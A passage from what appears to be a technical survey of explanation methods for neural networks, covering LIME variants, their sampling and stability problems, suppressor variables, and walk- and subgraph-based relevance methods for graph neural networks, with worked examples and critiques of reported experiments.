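| Wine | 0.499 | 0.273 | 0.202 |
| Diabetes | 0.242 | 0.145 | 0.139 |
| Breast cancer | 0.985 | 0.228 | 0.287 |
| Credit | 0.650 | 0.321 | 0.308 |
| Liver | 0.471 | 0.297 | 0.269 |

LEMON still uses a linear surrogate, so most of the improvement comes from better sampling. Adding hinges improves the surrogate less, and on the breast cancer data the surrogate with hinges did worse than LEMON. The hinges helped more with random forests.

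It is also unclear whether HF-LIME's better fit leads to better attributions. The method scores each hinge by its coefficient, whether or not the hinge is active at the explained input. For example, the surrogate 5·max(0, x − 3) is flat around x = 2, but x still gets a score of 5. The experiments measured the error of the surrogate's predictions and did not test these scores.

*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the decision boundary instead of the area around the input. It starts from 150 points near the input. For each one, it finds a small change that moves the point across the boundary, then a second that moves it back. The two resulting points lie close to the boundary on opposite sides. A logistic regression fitted to all 150 pairs approximates the boundary, and its coefficients form the explanation.

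Khadka and colleagues tested ABLE on 18 neural networks, combining six datasets with three architectures. The ABLE version with the highest fidelity had an average R² of 0.906, compared with 0.502 for LIME. On one network trained to classify forest cover, the values were 0.972 for ABLE and 0.026 for LIME. But this study, too, evaluated the two methods on different samples. ABLE's samples lay within a radius of 0.2 around the input, while LIME's came from its own, wider sampler, so an unknown part of the difference comes from testing ABLE on a smaller region that is easier to fit.

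For an input far from any decision boundary, ABLE's coefficients describe the place where the decision would change rather than how the output behaves at the input. Three of ABLE's four versions use the network's gradients to find the boundary, so they require access to its internals. The fourth needs only the network's outputs and had an average R² of 0.831, but it took two to four seconds per explanation, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for LIME.

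### Samples that could not occur

A surrogate can also match the network closely on inputs that nobody would submit. Burger examined this problem on the Adult dataset of US census records. He added normally distributed noise to five numerical columns (age, years of education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours) in 250 records, drawing 5,000 samples for each record. About 73% of the samples broke a physical constraint, usually because capital gains or losses were negative.

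This happens because most people have no capital gains or losses, and noise around zero is negative half the time. If the two columns vary independently, at least one is negative in 75% of samples. Preserving the correlations between columns did not help, as the rate was 73.2% with correlations and 72.9% without. Resampling real records from the neighbourhood produced no violations.

The 73% figure applies to this noise and these columns, not to LIME in general. Burger also ran LIME's own sampler on six columns of the same data, of which only age and working hours were numerical. Only 0.2% of those samples were physically impossible, but a detector based on distance to real records flagged 35.9% of all the samples as unusual, compared with 10.1% of real records it had not seen.

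Adding independent noise to strongly correlated features can produce many unusual samples. In a breast cancer dataset, the radius and perimeter of a cell nucleus have a correlation of about 0.998. Independent noise made 66.4% of the samples unusual, compared with 11.7% for noise that preserved the correlation. For radius and texture, which are only weakly correlated, both kinds of noise gave about 7%.

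A network is trained on little or no data resembling unusual samples, so its outputs for them can be arbitrary. A surrogate fitted to these outputs may explain behaviour that has no bearing on real cases. The surrogate can still be accurate, and someone testing how the network handles strange inputs may want such samples.

### Different runs, different explanations

LIME draws its samples at random, so two runs on the same input can return different scores. Garreau and von Luxburg prove for linear models that this variation shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it requires four times as many network evaluations. Their second paper extends the result to nonlinear models, but a narrow kernel with many features can require an impractical number of samples.

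Burger tested how much the sampling matters, using a random forest trained on six columns of the Adult dataset. For each of 250 people, he drew 1,500 samples from similar real records and fitted a surrogate with LIME's regression. He then changed the samples and compared the new coefficients with the originals. To measure fidelity, he compared each surrogate with the forest on the 50 most similar people in a separate part of the data.

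| Samples | Squared disagreement with the forest | Most important feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Original draw from real records | 0.0064 | – |
| New draw from the same records | 0.0064 | 8.0% |
| Original draw with all columns shuffled independently | 0.0066 | 20.4% |
| LIME's own sampler | 0.0172 | 90.0% |

Redrawing the samples alone changed the most important feature for one person in twelve. Shuffling the columns changed it for one in five, yet the surrogates predicted the forest's output almost as well as before. Different sets of coefficients can fit the same model about equally well, so high fidelity does not guarantee a unique explanation. LIME's own sampler gave very different explanations and a worse fit, but it also spreads its samples more widely, so the difference cannot be attributed to any one cause from this experiment.

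Stability can also mean that similar inputs get similar explanations. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, measured this on 30 test records from a 253-record dataset on food security in Madagascar. They added slight noise to each input and scored how similar the explanations remained, with 1 as the maximum. On a random forest, an exact algorithm for Shapley values scored 0.902 and LIME 0.700. On a neural network, KernelSHAP, which has to sample as LIME does, scored 0.694 and LIME 0.738. This suggests that random sampling causes much of the instability, although 30 records are a small sample.

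Several repairs change the sampling. DLIME replaces random samples with training records close to the input. GLIME (2023) builds the kernel into the sampler, as s-LIME and HF-LIME do, to avoid running the network on samples with almost no weight. In Khadka and colleagues' comparison, GLIME improved stability only slightly. They added a little noise to each input, then divided the number of features that ranked in the top five both before and after by the number that did so in either case. The average was 0.878 for LIME, 0.903 for GLIME and between 0.901 and 0.932 for the four versions of ABLE. GLIME's average R² was 0.502, the same as LIME's.

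BayesLIME (2021) estimates the uncertainty of an explanation. This can show a user that two features are too close in importance to rank, or that LIME needs more samples. It cannot correct a surrogate that has the wrong shape, because the coefficients of a straight line fitted to a curved function also become more certain as the number of samples grows.

Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that someone can deliberately make LIME and SHAP explanations of a biased model look harmless.

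### Features that help the network without being informative

A surrogate may describe the network correctly and still mislead a reader about the data. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus noise, x1 = s + d, and a second records only the noise, x2 = d. A network can recover the signal exactly by computing x1 − x2. A good surrogate returns the network's coefficients, 1 and −1, even though the second sensor on its own contains no information about the signal. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

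Gjølbye and colleagues give the example of a model that detects epilepsy from activity in one region of the brain and uses a probe in an unaffected region to cancel noise. An explanation that highlights both regions is faithful to the model, but a doctor who took both as signs of disease would be wrong about the unaffected region.

Their proposed repair, PatternLocal, starts with an ordinary surrogate and then reverses the regression. Instead of predicting the output from the features, it asks how well the surrogate's output predicts each feature among nearby training records:

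score of feature i = covariance(x_i, surrogate output) / variance(surrogate output)

In the example, the surrogate's output is s. The covariance of s with x1 equals the variance of s, so x1 gets a score of 1. The covariance of s with x2 is zero if the signal and the noise are independent, so x2 gets a score of 0.

PatternLocal can also handle nonlinear models. Gjølbye and colleagues consider three features, x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d and x3 = d, and the model (x1 − x3)·(x2 + x3), which equals s1·s2. At s1 = 2, s2 = 1 and d = 1, the derivatives with respect to x1, x2 and x3 are 1, 2 and 1. A gradient-based surrogate therefore gives the suppressor x3 the same weight as x1, while PatternLocal reduces the score of x3 to zero.

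The derivation of PatternLocal assumes that the features have the same covariances near the explained input as in the whole dataset. This is approximately true for a wide kernel. With a very narrow kernel that treats all directions alike, the features are almost uncorrelated among the nearby records, and PatternLocal returns the surrogate's original coefficients, apart from their scale. The correction therefore works best with a wide kernel, which makes the explanation less local.

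Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on artificial images that each contained one or two simple shapes on a noisy background. The shapes determined the correct class, so they knew which pixels mattered. Smoothing the noise across neighbouring pixels turned some of the background into suppressors. PatternLocal clearly outperformed LIME and the other attribution methods on the nonlinear tasks. However, when the shapes could move and rotate against smoothed noise, it did no better than simple edge detectors, which do not use the network. On brain scans with artificial lesions that lacked sharp edges, the edge detectors failed in the examples shown, and PatternLocal matched the lesions better than LIME did.

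PatternLocal needs training records similar to the explained input, with the same parts in roughly the same positions. Aligned medical scans meet this condition, but ordinary photographs often do not. PatternLocal can also give a score of 0 to an input the network depends on, as it does for the second sensor in the first example. If that sensor breaks and always returns zero, the network's output becomes s + d instead of s. An engineer may need to know about this dependence, which the original surrogate shows with its coefficient of −1.

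## Decomposition on graph networks: nodes, walks and subgraphs

A graph network takes node features and edges as input. The features enter at the first layer, as pixels do in an image classifier, but the edges determine which neurons are connected at every layer. A decomposition method therefore has to treat the edges either as part of the network or as part of the input. The first methods treated them as part of the network and divided the output among the nodes. Later methods divide it among walks, which show the route that information took through the graph but far outnumber the nodes.

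### Relevance for nodes

*Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Baldassarre and Azizpour, 2019) applied LRP and other existing explanation methods to two simple graph tasks. According to Yuan and colleagues, it used the ε rule. *Layerwise Relevance Visualization in Convolutional Text Graph Classifiers* (Schwarzenberg, Hübner and colleagues, 2019) used the z+ rule and explained in detail how to handle the edges.

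Their method applies to graph convolutional networks (GCNs), a common type in which each layer computes

new states = ReLU(Ã · H · W)

H contains one row of numbers for each node, and W contains the trained weights. Ã is the adjacency matrix with a self-loop (an edge from a node to itself) added to each node so that it keeps some of its own state. The entries of Ã are also scaled down for nodes with many neighbours.

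Schwarzenberg and colleagues split this calculation into two ordinary layers. The first multiplies each node's state by W, and the second combines neighbouring nodes, using the entries of Ã as fixed weights. The usual propagation rules then apply to both. If Ã were treated as an input, it would also receive relevance, which would make conservation hard to satisfy. They also moved the ReLU to between the two layers, because the z+ rule requires non-negative activations.

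One test of the method used a network that sorts sentences from medical abstracts into five categories, such as "method" and "result". Each word was a node, and the edges came from the sentence's grammar. Deleting the edges that carried the most relevance reduced the network's accuracy much faster than deleting those that carried the least.

*Excitation backpropagation*, which Pope and colleagues adapted to graph networks in 2019, reaches similar scores through probabilities. The output starts with a probability of 1, and each neuron passes its probability down to the neurons that feed it:

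P(i) = Σ_j P(i given j) · P(j)

Yuan and colleagues point out that the calculation closely resembles the z+ rule, so the two methods share the same strengths and weaknesses.

### What a node score hides

In a small example graph, three nodes are connected in a line, A–B–C, and each has a self-loop. Their initial states are 3, 0 and 1. The network has two layers, and each adds a node's own state to those of its neighbours, with all weights equal to 1. The output is the final state of C.

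| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After layer 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| After layer 2 | 7 | 8 | 5 |

The output is 5. LRP first divides it between the two states that C summed in the second layer, giving 4 to B and 1 to C. In the first layer, B's 4 came from A (3) and C (1), and C's 1 came from C itself. A, B and C therefore receive relevances of 3, 0 and 2. Excitation backpropagation gives the same result as fractions of the output (0.6, 0 and 0.4).

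B scores zero, yet deleting B lowers the output from 5 to 1, because A's information can reach C only through B. The zero correctly reflects that B's initial state contributed nothing, but a reader could easily conclude that B is irrelevant.

B holds 4 of the 5 units of relevance in the hidden layer, which reveals part of its role. Schwarzenberg and colleagues show these hidden scores and the relevance that each edge carries from one layer to the next. Yuan and colleagues overlook these edge scores when they list LRP as a method that scores only nodes.

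*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* proves that in a network without activation functions, the gradient for an edge in one layer equals the drop in output from removing that edge from that layer alone. In the example, removing B→C from the second layer lowers the output by 4 and removing A→B from the first layer lowers it by 3, the same amounts of relevance that the two edges carry. With ReLUs, the gradient and the drop may differ, but they remained very similar in tests on trained networks.

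However, edge scores do not show which messages continued along which edges. If two messages enter a node and two leave it, the same four scores can fit several different pairings. To tell them apart, a method has to score whole walks:

| Walk | Relevance |
|---|---|
| A→B→C | 3 |
| B→B→C | 0 |
| C→B→C | 1 |
| B→C→C | 0 |
| C→C→C | 1 |

The scores of the walks through B add up to 4, which is the effect of deleting B. Grouping the walks by their first node and summing the scores in each group gives the node scores of 3, 0 and 2.

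### Why a network with T layers needs a T-order expansion

Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, derive walk scores by treating the graph as the input. Let a be the weight of the edge A–B, b the weight of B–C and c the weight of C's self-loop. All three equal 1 in the example, and the output is

f = 3·a·b + b² + c²

The remaining walks start at B and contribute nothing. Each edge weight can appear twice in a term because the graph enters both layers.

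Gradient × input gives the edges scores of 3, 5 and 2. These add up to 10, twice the output, because every walk uses two edges and the method assigns the walk's full value to each. A first-order method therefore cannot divide the output among the edges of a two-layer network without counting it twice.

Schnake and colleagues use a Taylor expansion of order T for a network with T layers. Each term belongs to a collection of T edges, in which the same edge may occur more than once:

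R = (1/α!) · (∂^T f / ∂λ_1 … ∂λ_T) · λ_1 · … · λ_T

Here the λ's are the edge weights. The factor α! corrects for repeated edges, and is 2 when a collection of two contains the same edge twice. In the example, the collection {a, b} receives 3. The second derivative with respect to b is 2, so {b, b} receives ½ · 2 = 1, and {c, c} receives 1 in the same way, for a total of 5.

These terms add up to the whole output if the functions that update the nodes and read out the result are piecewise linear and their outputs double when their inputs double. ReLU layers without biases meet both conditions. Under these conditions, multiplying every edge weight by s multiplies the output of a T-layer network by s^T, so an expansion around a graph with vanishing edge weights contains only terms of order T.

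A walk gives more detail than a collection of edges because it also records their order. On an undirected graph, for instance, the walks A→B→C and C→B→A use the same two edges in opposite directions.

### Computing walk scores by nested propagation

Calculating high-order derivatives directly is impractical in a large network, but Schnake and colleagues prove that a series of first-order steps gives the same result. The first step applies gradient × input to the edges of the top layer. The next step treats the relevance of one of those edges as a new output and divides it among the edges of the layer below. Repeating this down to the first layer gives the score of one complete walk.

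This version has the usual faults of gradient × input, including noise in deep networks and missing relevance when there are biases. GNN-LRP therefore replaces each step with an LRP step. For a GCN, the rule is

R_jKL… = Σ_k [ λ_JK·h_j·ŵ_jk / Σ_J Σ_j λ_JK·h_j·ŵ_jk ] · R_kL…

Capital letters stand for nodes and small letters for the neurons inside them, so j is a neuron of node J. The activation of j is h_j, and λ_JK is the weight of the edge from J to K. The weight ŵ equals w + γ·max(0, w), as in the γ rule. Ordinary LRP would add up the relevance that neuron j receives from all the nodes above it, but GNN-LRP keeps the contributions from different nodes separate, so it records which nodes the relevance passed through.

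In the example, the first step assigns 4 to B→C and 1 to C→C. The second step divides the 4 into 3 for A→B→C, 0 for B→B→C and 1 for C→B→C. It also assigns the 1 from C→C to C→C→C.

When γ is above zero, the scores are no longer the terms of the Taylor expansion. Schnake and colleagues justify the rule with a deep Taylor argument, based on the assumption that the influence of the higher layers is locally constant. Sixt and Landgraf's objections to that assumption apply here too, so the case for GNN-LRP rests mainly on how well it performs.

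### Sentences, molecules and images

Schnake and colleagues tested the scores by using them to choose the order in which to add or remove nodes. In the first task, they started with an empty graph and added nodes to raise the output as quickly as possible. In the second, they removed nodes from the full graph while trying to change the output as little as possible. The table gives the average output during the first task, where higher is better, and the average change during the second, where lower is better. Scales differ between networks. GNNExplainer, the comparison method in the fourth column, learns which edges to keep.

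| Network and task | Node scores (LRP) | Walks, gradient × input | GNN-LRP | GNNExplainer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, adding | 19.58 | 19.95 | 20.05 | 20.23 | 15.27 |
| Sentiment, removing | 21.16 | 20.72 | 20.12 | 20.37 | 22.89 |
| Molecular energy, adding | 10.39 | 10.47 | 10.47 | 10.41 | 8.00 |
| Molecular energy, removing | 5.44 | 5.39 | 5.39 | 5.43 | 7.97 |
| Dipole moment, adding | 0.87 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.01 | 0.38 |
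| Dipole moment, removing | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Images, adding | 13.18 | 12.03 | 14.04 | – | 7.90 |
| Images, removing | 6.67 | 7.78 | 6.05 | – | 11.47 |

Schnake and colleagues describe GNN-LRP as systematically the best method, but GNNExplainer did slightly better on the task of adding words to sentences. The advantage of walks over node scores also varies, from large for the dipole moment to tiny for molecular energy. On images, node scores from LRP did better than walk scores from gradient × input, so the propagation rule mattered more there than the choice between nodes and walks.

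The sentiment network was a two-layer GCN that processed each sentence as a tree of grammatical relations. In one sentence, GNN-LRP gave a positive score to the words "the best movies" and a negative one to "boring pictures". Schnake and colleagues compared this network with a simpler model that added up separate word scores. The simpler model treated "like" as positive even though it followed "didn't", while the graph network took the combination into account.

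The walks also pointed to mistakes. The network wrongly classified a sarcastic sentence as positive, and the relevant walks covered only short phrases such as "more entertained". It also treated the name "Hugh Grant" as positive evidence and "Sandra Bullock" as negative. Schnake and colleagues found another such bias, towards the name "Lewis", by averaging walk scores over the whole dataset, without inspecting each explanation.

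The experiment on **molecules** used SchNet, a network that predicts chemical properties from atom types and the distances between atoms. It was trained on 110,000 molecules. In its prediction of the energy of paracetamol, most of the relevance belonged to walks that stayed on one atom or crossed only one bond. Averaged over 1,000 molecules, double bonds contributed more to stability than single bonds, and triple bonds more still. This agrees with chemistry, although the network was not given the bond types.

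The dipole moment measures how unevenly charge is distributed across a molecule. The walk scores for predicting it were concentrated towards the positive and negative ends of the molecule, as a chemist would expect. But this agreement is weaker evidence for the method than the tests of adding and removing atoms, because an accurate network might have used other features that correlate with these patterns.

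For images, they treated VGG-16 as a graph network whose nodes are positions on a grid. In a photograph that the network classified as "dumbbell", the third and fourth blocks of layers responded separately to the dumbbell and to the arm holding it. In the fifth block, walks from both converged near the wrist, which suggests that the network had merged them into one concept. A heatmap could show that both mattered, but not at what stage the network combined them.

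### Adding up the walks in a subgraph

Tracing every walk quickly becomes impractical as layers are added. If each node has ten neighbours, including itself, a single output node has 100 walks in a two-layer network and 10 million in a seven-layer one. GNN-LRP in its original form needs a separate pass through the network for each walk.

Users often want a score for a *subgraph*, such as a group of atoms, rather than a list of walks. Schnake and colleagues define this score as the sum of the scores of all walks that never leave the subgraph. For B and C in the example, the sum is 0 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. The network also outputs 2 if A is deleted. The two numbers agree because this network has no activation functions. In a ReLU network, deleting a node can switch neurons on or off, so the two numbers may differ.

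*Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (Xiong, Schnake et al., 2022) presents a method for computing the sum without listing the walks. At each layer, the method adds up the relevance that each node receives from all nodes in the subgraph and discards any relevance that goes outside it. For the subgraph of B and C, the output of 5 again splits into 4 for B and 1 for C. B's 4 then splits into 3 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C, and the method discards the 3. C's 1 goes back to C, so the total is 2.

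This works because every walk through a node shares the later part of the calculation, so a sum of products can become a product of sums. For a subgraph of |S| nodes and a network of L layers, the number of steps falls from the order of |S|^L to L·|S|². The saving is exact, since the method returns the same score as the full list of walks. Xiong and colleagues measured these times for subgraphs of five nodes:

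| Network and data | All walks | Message passing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, artificial graphs | 0.22 s | 0.004 s |
| 5 layers, artificial graphs | 6.1 s | 0.006 s |
| 7 layers, artificial graphs | 142 s | 0.010 s |
| 3 layers, sentences | 316 s | 0.030 s |

They also point out that the original definition ignores every walk that leaves the subgraph, even briefly. Their generalised score includes such walks but multiplies their relevance by a discount α for each step spent outside. With α = 0.5, the walk A→B→C adds 1.5 to the score of the subgraph {B, C}, raising it from 2 to 3.5.

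The best discount α depended on the task. It was close to zero for finding a planted pattern in otherwise random graphs, because the surroundings contained no useful information. On molecules and sentences, other values sometimes ordered the nodes better. With the best α for each method, the new score beat the alternatives in six of eight comparisons. But Xiong and colleagues give no way to choose α in advance, so a user may not get the same results.

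### Searching for the most relevant walks

A subgraph's score doesn't show which walks within it mattered most. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2023), in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, therefore developed two algorithms that search directly for the highest-scoring walks.

The first algorithm is an exact search over walks through single neurons. The score of such a walk is a product with one factor per layer, and the best way to continue from a neuron does not depend on the rest of the walk, so the algorithm keeps only the best continuation for each neuron. Because factors can be negative, it ranks walks by the absolute value of their scores and continues until it has found enough positive ones.

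However, people usually want walks between nodes, and each of these combines many walks between neurons. The best continuation then depends on which neurons in a node matter, so the same shortcut doesn't work. The second algorithm, AMP-ave, approximates the answer by choosing each step as if all the neurons in a node divided their relevance among the neurons below in the same proportions.

In tests on graphs small enough for a full search, AMP-ave found most of the best walks when γ was at least 0.2 but did poorly when γ was 0. A larger γ makes the neurons' proportions more alike. Sixt and colleagues identified this similarity as the reason some LRP rules lose information about the higher layers. The search is therefore most reliable when the walk scores depend least on how relevance was spread among the neurons above.

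Xiong and colleagues also simulated epidemics among 1,000 people, 2% of whom were infected at the start. They trained a four-layer network to predict who would be infected after four steps. Its accuracy was 82.5%, close to the 83.1% possible with full knowledge of the simulation. The true chain of infection was among AMP-ave's five best walks in 94% of cases. Finding the single best walk took 0.14 seconds, whereas checking every walk would have taken an estimated 10¹¹ seconds, or more than 3,000 years.

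*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* offers a faster search. Jesse He and colleagues describe it as exact for any graph network without skip connections. The search works backwards through the computation graph and keeps only the best continuation from each node. Its running time grows with the number of edges, while Xiong and colleagues estimate that the running time of AMP-ave grows with the square of the number of nodes. For a graph with 1,000 nodes and 4,000 edges, that means 4,000 connections per layer instead of a million possible pairs of nodes.

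The claim of exactness is too strong when a node's state contains several numbers. Suppose a node holds (2, 3), and two routes lead from it to the output. One uses only the first number and the other only the second, which can happen if different neurons are active along the two routes. The algorithm compares 2 with 3 and keeps the second route. But the 2 may have come from a single neighbour, and the 3 from three neighbours that contributed 1 each. The best walk then starts at that single neighbour and scores 2, but the algorithm has discarded its route and returns a walk that scores 1.

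Even so, the search worked well in practice. Jesse He and colleagues trained a network to predict how many steps separate a person from the nearest infected one. Their algorithm recovered 99.07% of the true paths, and AMP-ave recovered 91.12%. Both took almost the same time, about eight seconds. They used plain gradients, which correspond to γ = 0, the setting where Xiong and colleagues had found AMP-ave inaccurate. The gap might be smaller with the larger values of γ that GNN-LRP normally uses.

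### Following a group of nodes forward

DEGREE (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extends contextual decomposition to graphs. The user chooses a group of nodes instead of a phrase. The network combines neighbouring nodes by summing, so the group's contribution and the remainder pass through this step separately. The method splits each bias between the two in proportion to their absolute sizes.

At a ReLU, the group's part comes first:

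group's part = ReLU(group)

remainder = ReLU(group + rest) − ReLU(group)

If the group contributes 2 to a neuron and the rest of the graph contributes −1, the neuron outputs 1 and the group's score is ReLU(2) = 2. The rest of the graph, scored the same way, gets ReLU(−1) = 0. The two scores add up to 2, although the neuron outputs only 1. Feng and colleagues regard this lack of additivity as an advantage because it lets a group's score differ from the sum of its members' scores.

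To find an important subgraph, DEGREE starts with single nodes and repeatedly merges them with neighbours that have an unusually strong effect on the score. As *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) notes, this search is greedy, so it can miss a better combination that starts with a less promising step.

In one example, the network correctly classified a molecule as mutagenic, meaning that it causes genetic mutations. A nitro group (NO₂) had a moderately positive score on its own and the carbon ring had a negative one, but joined together they had a strongly positive score. This matches the chemistry, since nitro groups attached to carbon rings are known to cause mutations. Feng and colleagues also report that DEGREE identified the relevant bonds in such molecules better than four other methods.

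DEGREE does not solve the problem in the path example, however. It labels information by the node where it starts, and B starts with zero, so B's score is zero even though B passes on most of the information that reaches C. The method can detect that two groups of nodes interact, but it cannot detect that a node matters only because it connects other nodes.

DEGREE's rule for graph attention networks, which learn how strongly each neighbour should count, also raises a doubt. It divides an attention weight between the group and the rest in proportion to exp(|group|) and exp(|rest|). If the group contributes 0 to an attention score and the rest contributes 1, the group still receives 1/(1 + e), or about 27% of the weight.

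### Sharing each product among its factors

GOAt (Graph Output Attribution), by Lu, Mills and colleagues (2024), assigns each edge its own score. It writes the output as a sum of products, each containing a node feature, the edges along a route, the network's weights and a record of which neurons were active. It then divides each product equally among its factors.

In the path example, the walk A→B→C contributes 3·1·1 = 3. If we count only the feature and the edges as factors, this 3 is split equally, so A's feature, the edge A–B and the edge B–C each receive 1. B's feature still receives nothing, but both of its edges now have positive scores. AttnLRP's rule for products follows the same logic.

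Jesse He and colleagues show that each of these products is the score of a walk between single neurons, computed with gradient × input. GOAt therefore starts from much the same quantities as GNN-LRP but combines them differently. It also corrects for biases and for the way the inputs determine which neurons are active. Because of the shared structure, GOAt could use fast algorithms developed for LRP, although it normally requires a separate derivation for each network.

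### New rules for each architecture

Yuan and colleagues raise the same objection to GNN-LRP, that someone has to derive its rules again for every type of graph network, which makes it hard to use for chemists or biologists who are not experts in neural networks. Schnake and colleagues provide rules for three types. The rule given above is for GCNs. Graph isomorphism networks apply a small neural network after combining the neighbours, so relevance has to pass through that network first. Spectral networks combine neighbours through several matrices at once and need a third rule.

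Some of this work can be automated. Schnake and colleagues rewrite the forward pass so that its output stays the same but ordinary gradient software returns the LRP scores. Xiong and colleagues' algorithms also work with any rule that divides relevance in proportion to fixed shares. With both methods, someone still has to choose the shares.

Schnake and colleagues had to adapt their method to SchNet's architecture. Its structure did not allow the γ rule, so they used the basic rule instead, which makes the two walk methods' scores for molecules identical in the table. SchNet also computes the dipole moment as the length of a vector, which violates the conditions for the expansion. They therefore explained the vector's component in its predicted direction, which is linear and has the same value as the length.

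Yuan and colleagues also object that GNN-LRP only approximates the terms of the Taylor expansion, perhaps inaccurately. This objection applies to GNN-LRP with γ above zero, but not to the gradient × input version, which computes those terms exactly when the conditions hold. On images, however, the exact method did worse than the approximation at both adding and removing nodes, so being closer to the Taylor terms does not necessarily make an explanation more faithful.

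## Surrogates for graph networks

A surrogate method can in principle explain any type of graph network without new propagation rules. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* identifies two steps in these methods, sampling nearby inputs and fitting a simple model. Both steps are harder with graphs. LIME can grey out one patch of a photograph without changing the rest, but removing a node also removes its edges and may disconnect other nodes from the target. Fitting a simple model is harder because a weighted sum of nodes has no term for a node that matters only as a link between two others.

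### What counts as a nearby graph

The path A–B–C from the previous section shows how much depends on the first step. Its initial states are 3, 0 and 1, and the output at C is 5. Here are three ways to switch off a node, with the leave-one-out score that each one gives:

| How the node is switched off | Output without A | Score of A | Output without B | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set its feature to zero | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
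| Set its feature to the average of the three nodes | 3.33 | 1.67 | 7.67 | −2.67 |
| Remove it and its edges | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

B is irrelevant, harmful or the most important neighbour, depending on the row. All three scores are correct, but they measure different things. The first two rows measure the effect of B's own feature, and the last also includes the information that passes through B.

Gradually weakening edges was rarely an option either, because most graph software at the time could not run a network on edges with fractional weights (Vu and Thai, 2020, *PGM-Explainer*).

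### Neighbouring nodes as samples

*GraphLIME* (Huang, Yamada and colleagues, 2020) avoids the problem by leaving the graph unchanged. To explain the prediction at one node, it collects all nodes within a few steps of that node (two in the paper's experiments). Each neighbour is one sample, made up of its features and the network's output for it. The method then looks for features that vary with the output.

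To find them it uses HSIC Lasso, named after a measure of statistical dependence called the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion. For each feature k, it builds a table K⁽ᵏ⁾ that compares every pair of nodes i and j:

K⁽ᵏ⁾_ij = exp(−(x_i − x_j)² / (2σ²))

Each entry in a feature's table is 1 if the two nodes have the same value for that feature and falls towards 0 as their values move apart. A second table, L, compares the outputs in the same way. The method centres each table so that each row and column adds up to zero, and scales it so that its squared entries add up to 1. The dependence between a feature and the output is the sum of the products of matching entries. It is high when nodes with similar feature values also have similar outputs, even if the relationship is not linear.

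The surrogate approximates L by a weighted sum of the feature tables:

minimise ½ · ‖L − Σ_k β_k·K⁽ᵏ⁾‖² + ρ · Σ_k β_k, with every β_k ≥ 0

The first term is the squared error over all entries, and the second is the Lasso penalty. Suppose there are four neighbours:

| Neighbour | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

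After centring and scaling, feature 1 and the output have identical tables, with ¼ for each matching pair and −¼ for each non-matching pair. Their dependence is 16 · 1/16 = 1. For feature 2, the positive and negative products cancel, so its dependence on the output is 0. With ρ = 0.1, the coefficients are 0.9 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2.

GraphLIME's optimisation problem is convex, as *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021) notes, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. The method also draws no random samples, which removes one cause of LIME's instability.

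However, the coefficients don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the output. Feature 1 would get the same coefficient of 0.9 if a value of 1 lowered the output. If two features are exact copies, the objective depends only on the sum of their coefficients, so the explanation may omit one that the network uses.

The method also pairs each node's output with that node's own features. In the path example, the (feature, output) pairs for A, B and C are (3, 7), (0, 8) and (1, 5). B has the highest output even though its feature is zero, because its output comes entirely from its neighbours. The pairs don't show this. Huang and colleagues mention that one could restrict the comparisons to connected nodes, but they compared all pairs of nodes.

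GraphLIME returns nothing if all nodes have identical features. Every entry of K⁽ᵏ⁾ is then 1, and centring turns the table into zeros. Such a table cannot reduce the error, so the penalty sets its coefficient to zero. This happens in BA-Shapes, a common synthetic benchmark that attaches 80 five-node "houses" to a random graph of 300 nodes. The network has to predict each node's position in a house. *GraphSVX* (Duval and Malliaros, 2021) states that the features in BA-Shapes are constant, and leaves GraphLIME out of its comparison because GraphLIME does not explain structure. GraphLIME does not apply to graph classification either, because the neighbours then have no outputs of their own.

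Huang and colleagues tested GraphLIME on Cora and Pubmed, two citation networks in which the features record the words in each paper. They marked 30% of the features as untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if it changed when they removed those features. A simulated user then tried to identify the trustworthy predictions from ten-feature explanations. The table gives the user's F1 scores in per cent. F1 combines the share of the predictions the user trusted that were trustworthy with the share of all trustworthy predictions that the user found. GraphSAGE and GAT are common types of graph network.

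| Network and data | GraphLIME | LIME | GNNExplainer | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE, Cora | 95.3 | 89.3 | 77.6 | 40.4 |
| GraphSAGE, Pubmed | 92.5 | 83.6 | 79.5 | 21.9 |
| GAT, Cora | 96.1 | 91.3 | 73.7 | 37.1 |
| GAT, Pubmed | 92.1 | 79.1 | 70.8 | 36.2 |

The comparison with GNNExplainer is uneven. The simulated user rejected a prediction if GNNExplainer's explanation contained even one untrustworthy feature. For LIME and GraphLIME, the user rejected it only if removing such features changed the prediction of a linear approximation. Under the stricter rule, about 97% of random ten-feature explanations would lead to rejection. GraphLIME's lead over LIME is better evidence, because the same rule applied to both.

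### Changing node features

PGM-Explainer scores nodes instead of features. It picks nodes at random, replaces their features with the average over all nodes, and runs the network. For every node within reach of the target node, it records whether that node's features were replaced and whether the prediction for that node changed substantially. It repeats this many times (800 to 4,000 on the synthetic datasets), then discards the nodes whose records are statistically independent of the target's.

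The surrogate is a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. The search for a good diagram maximises the Bayesian information criterion:

score = log-likelihood − ½ · log(n) · (number of parameters)

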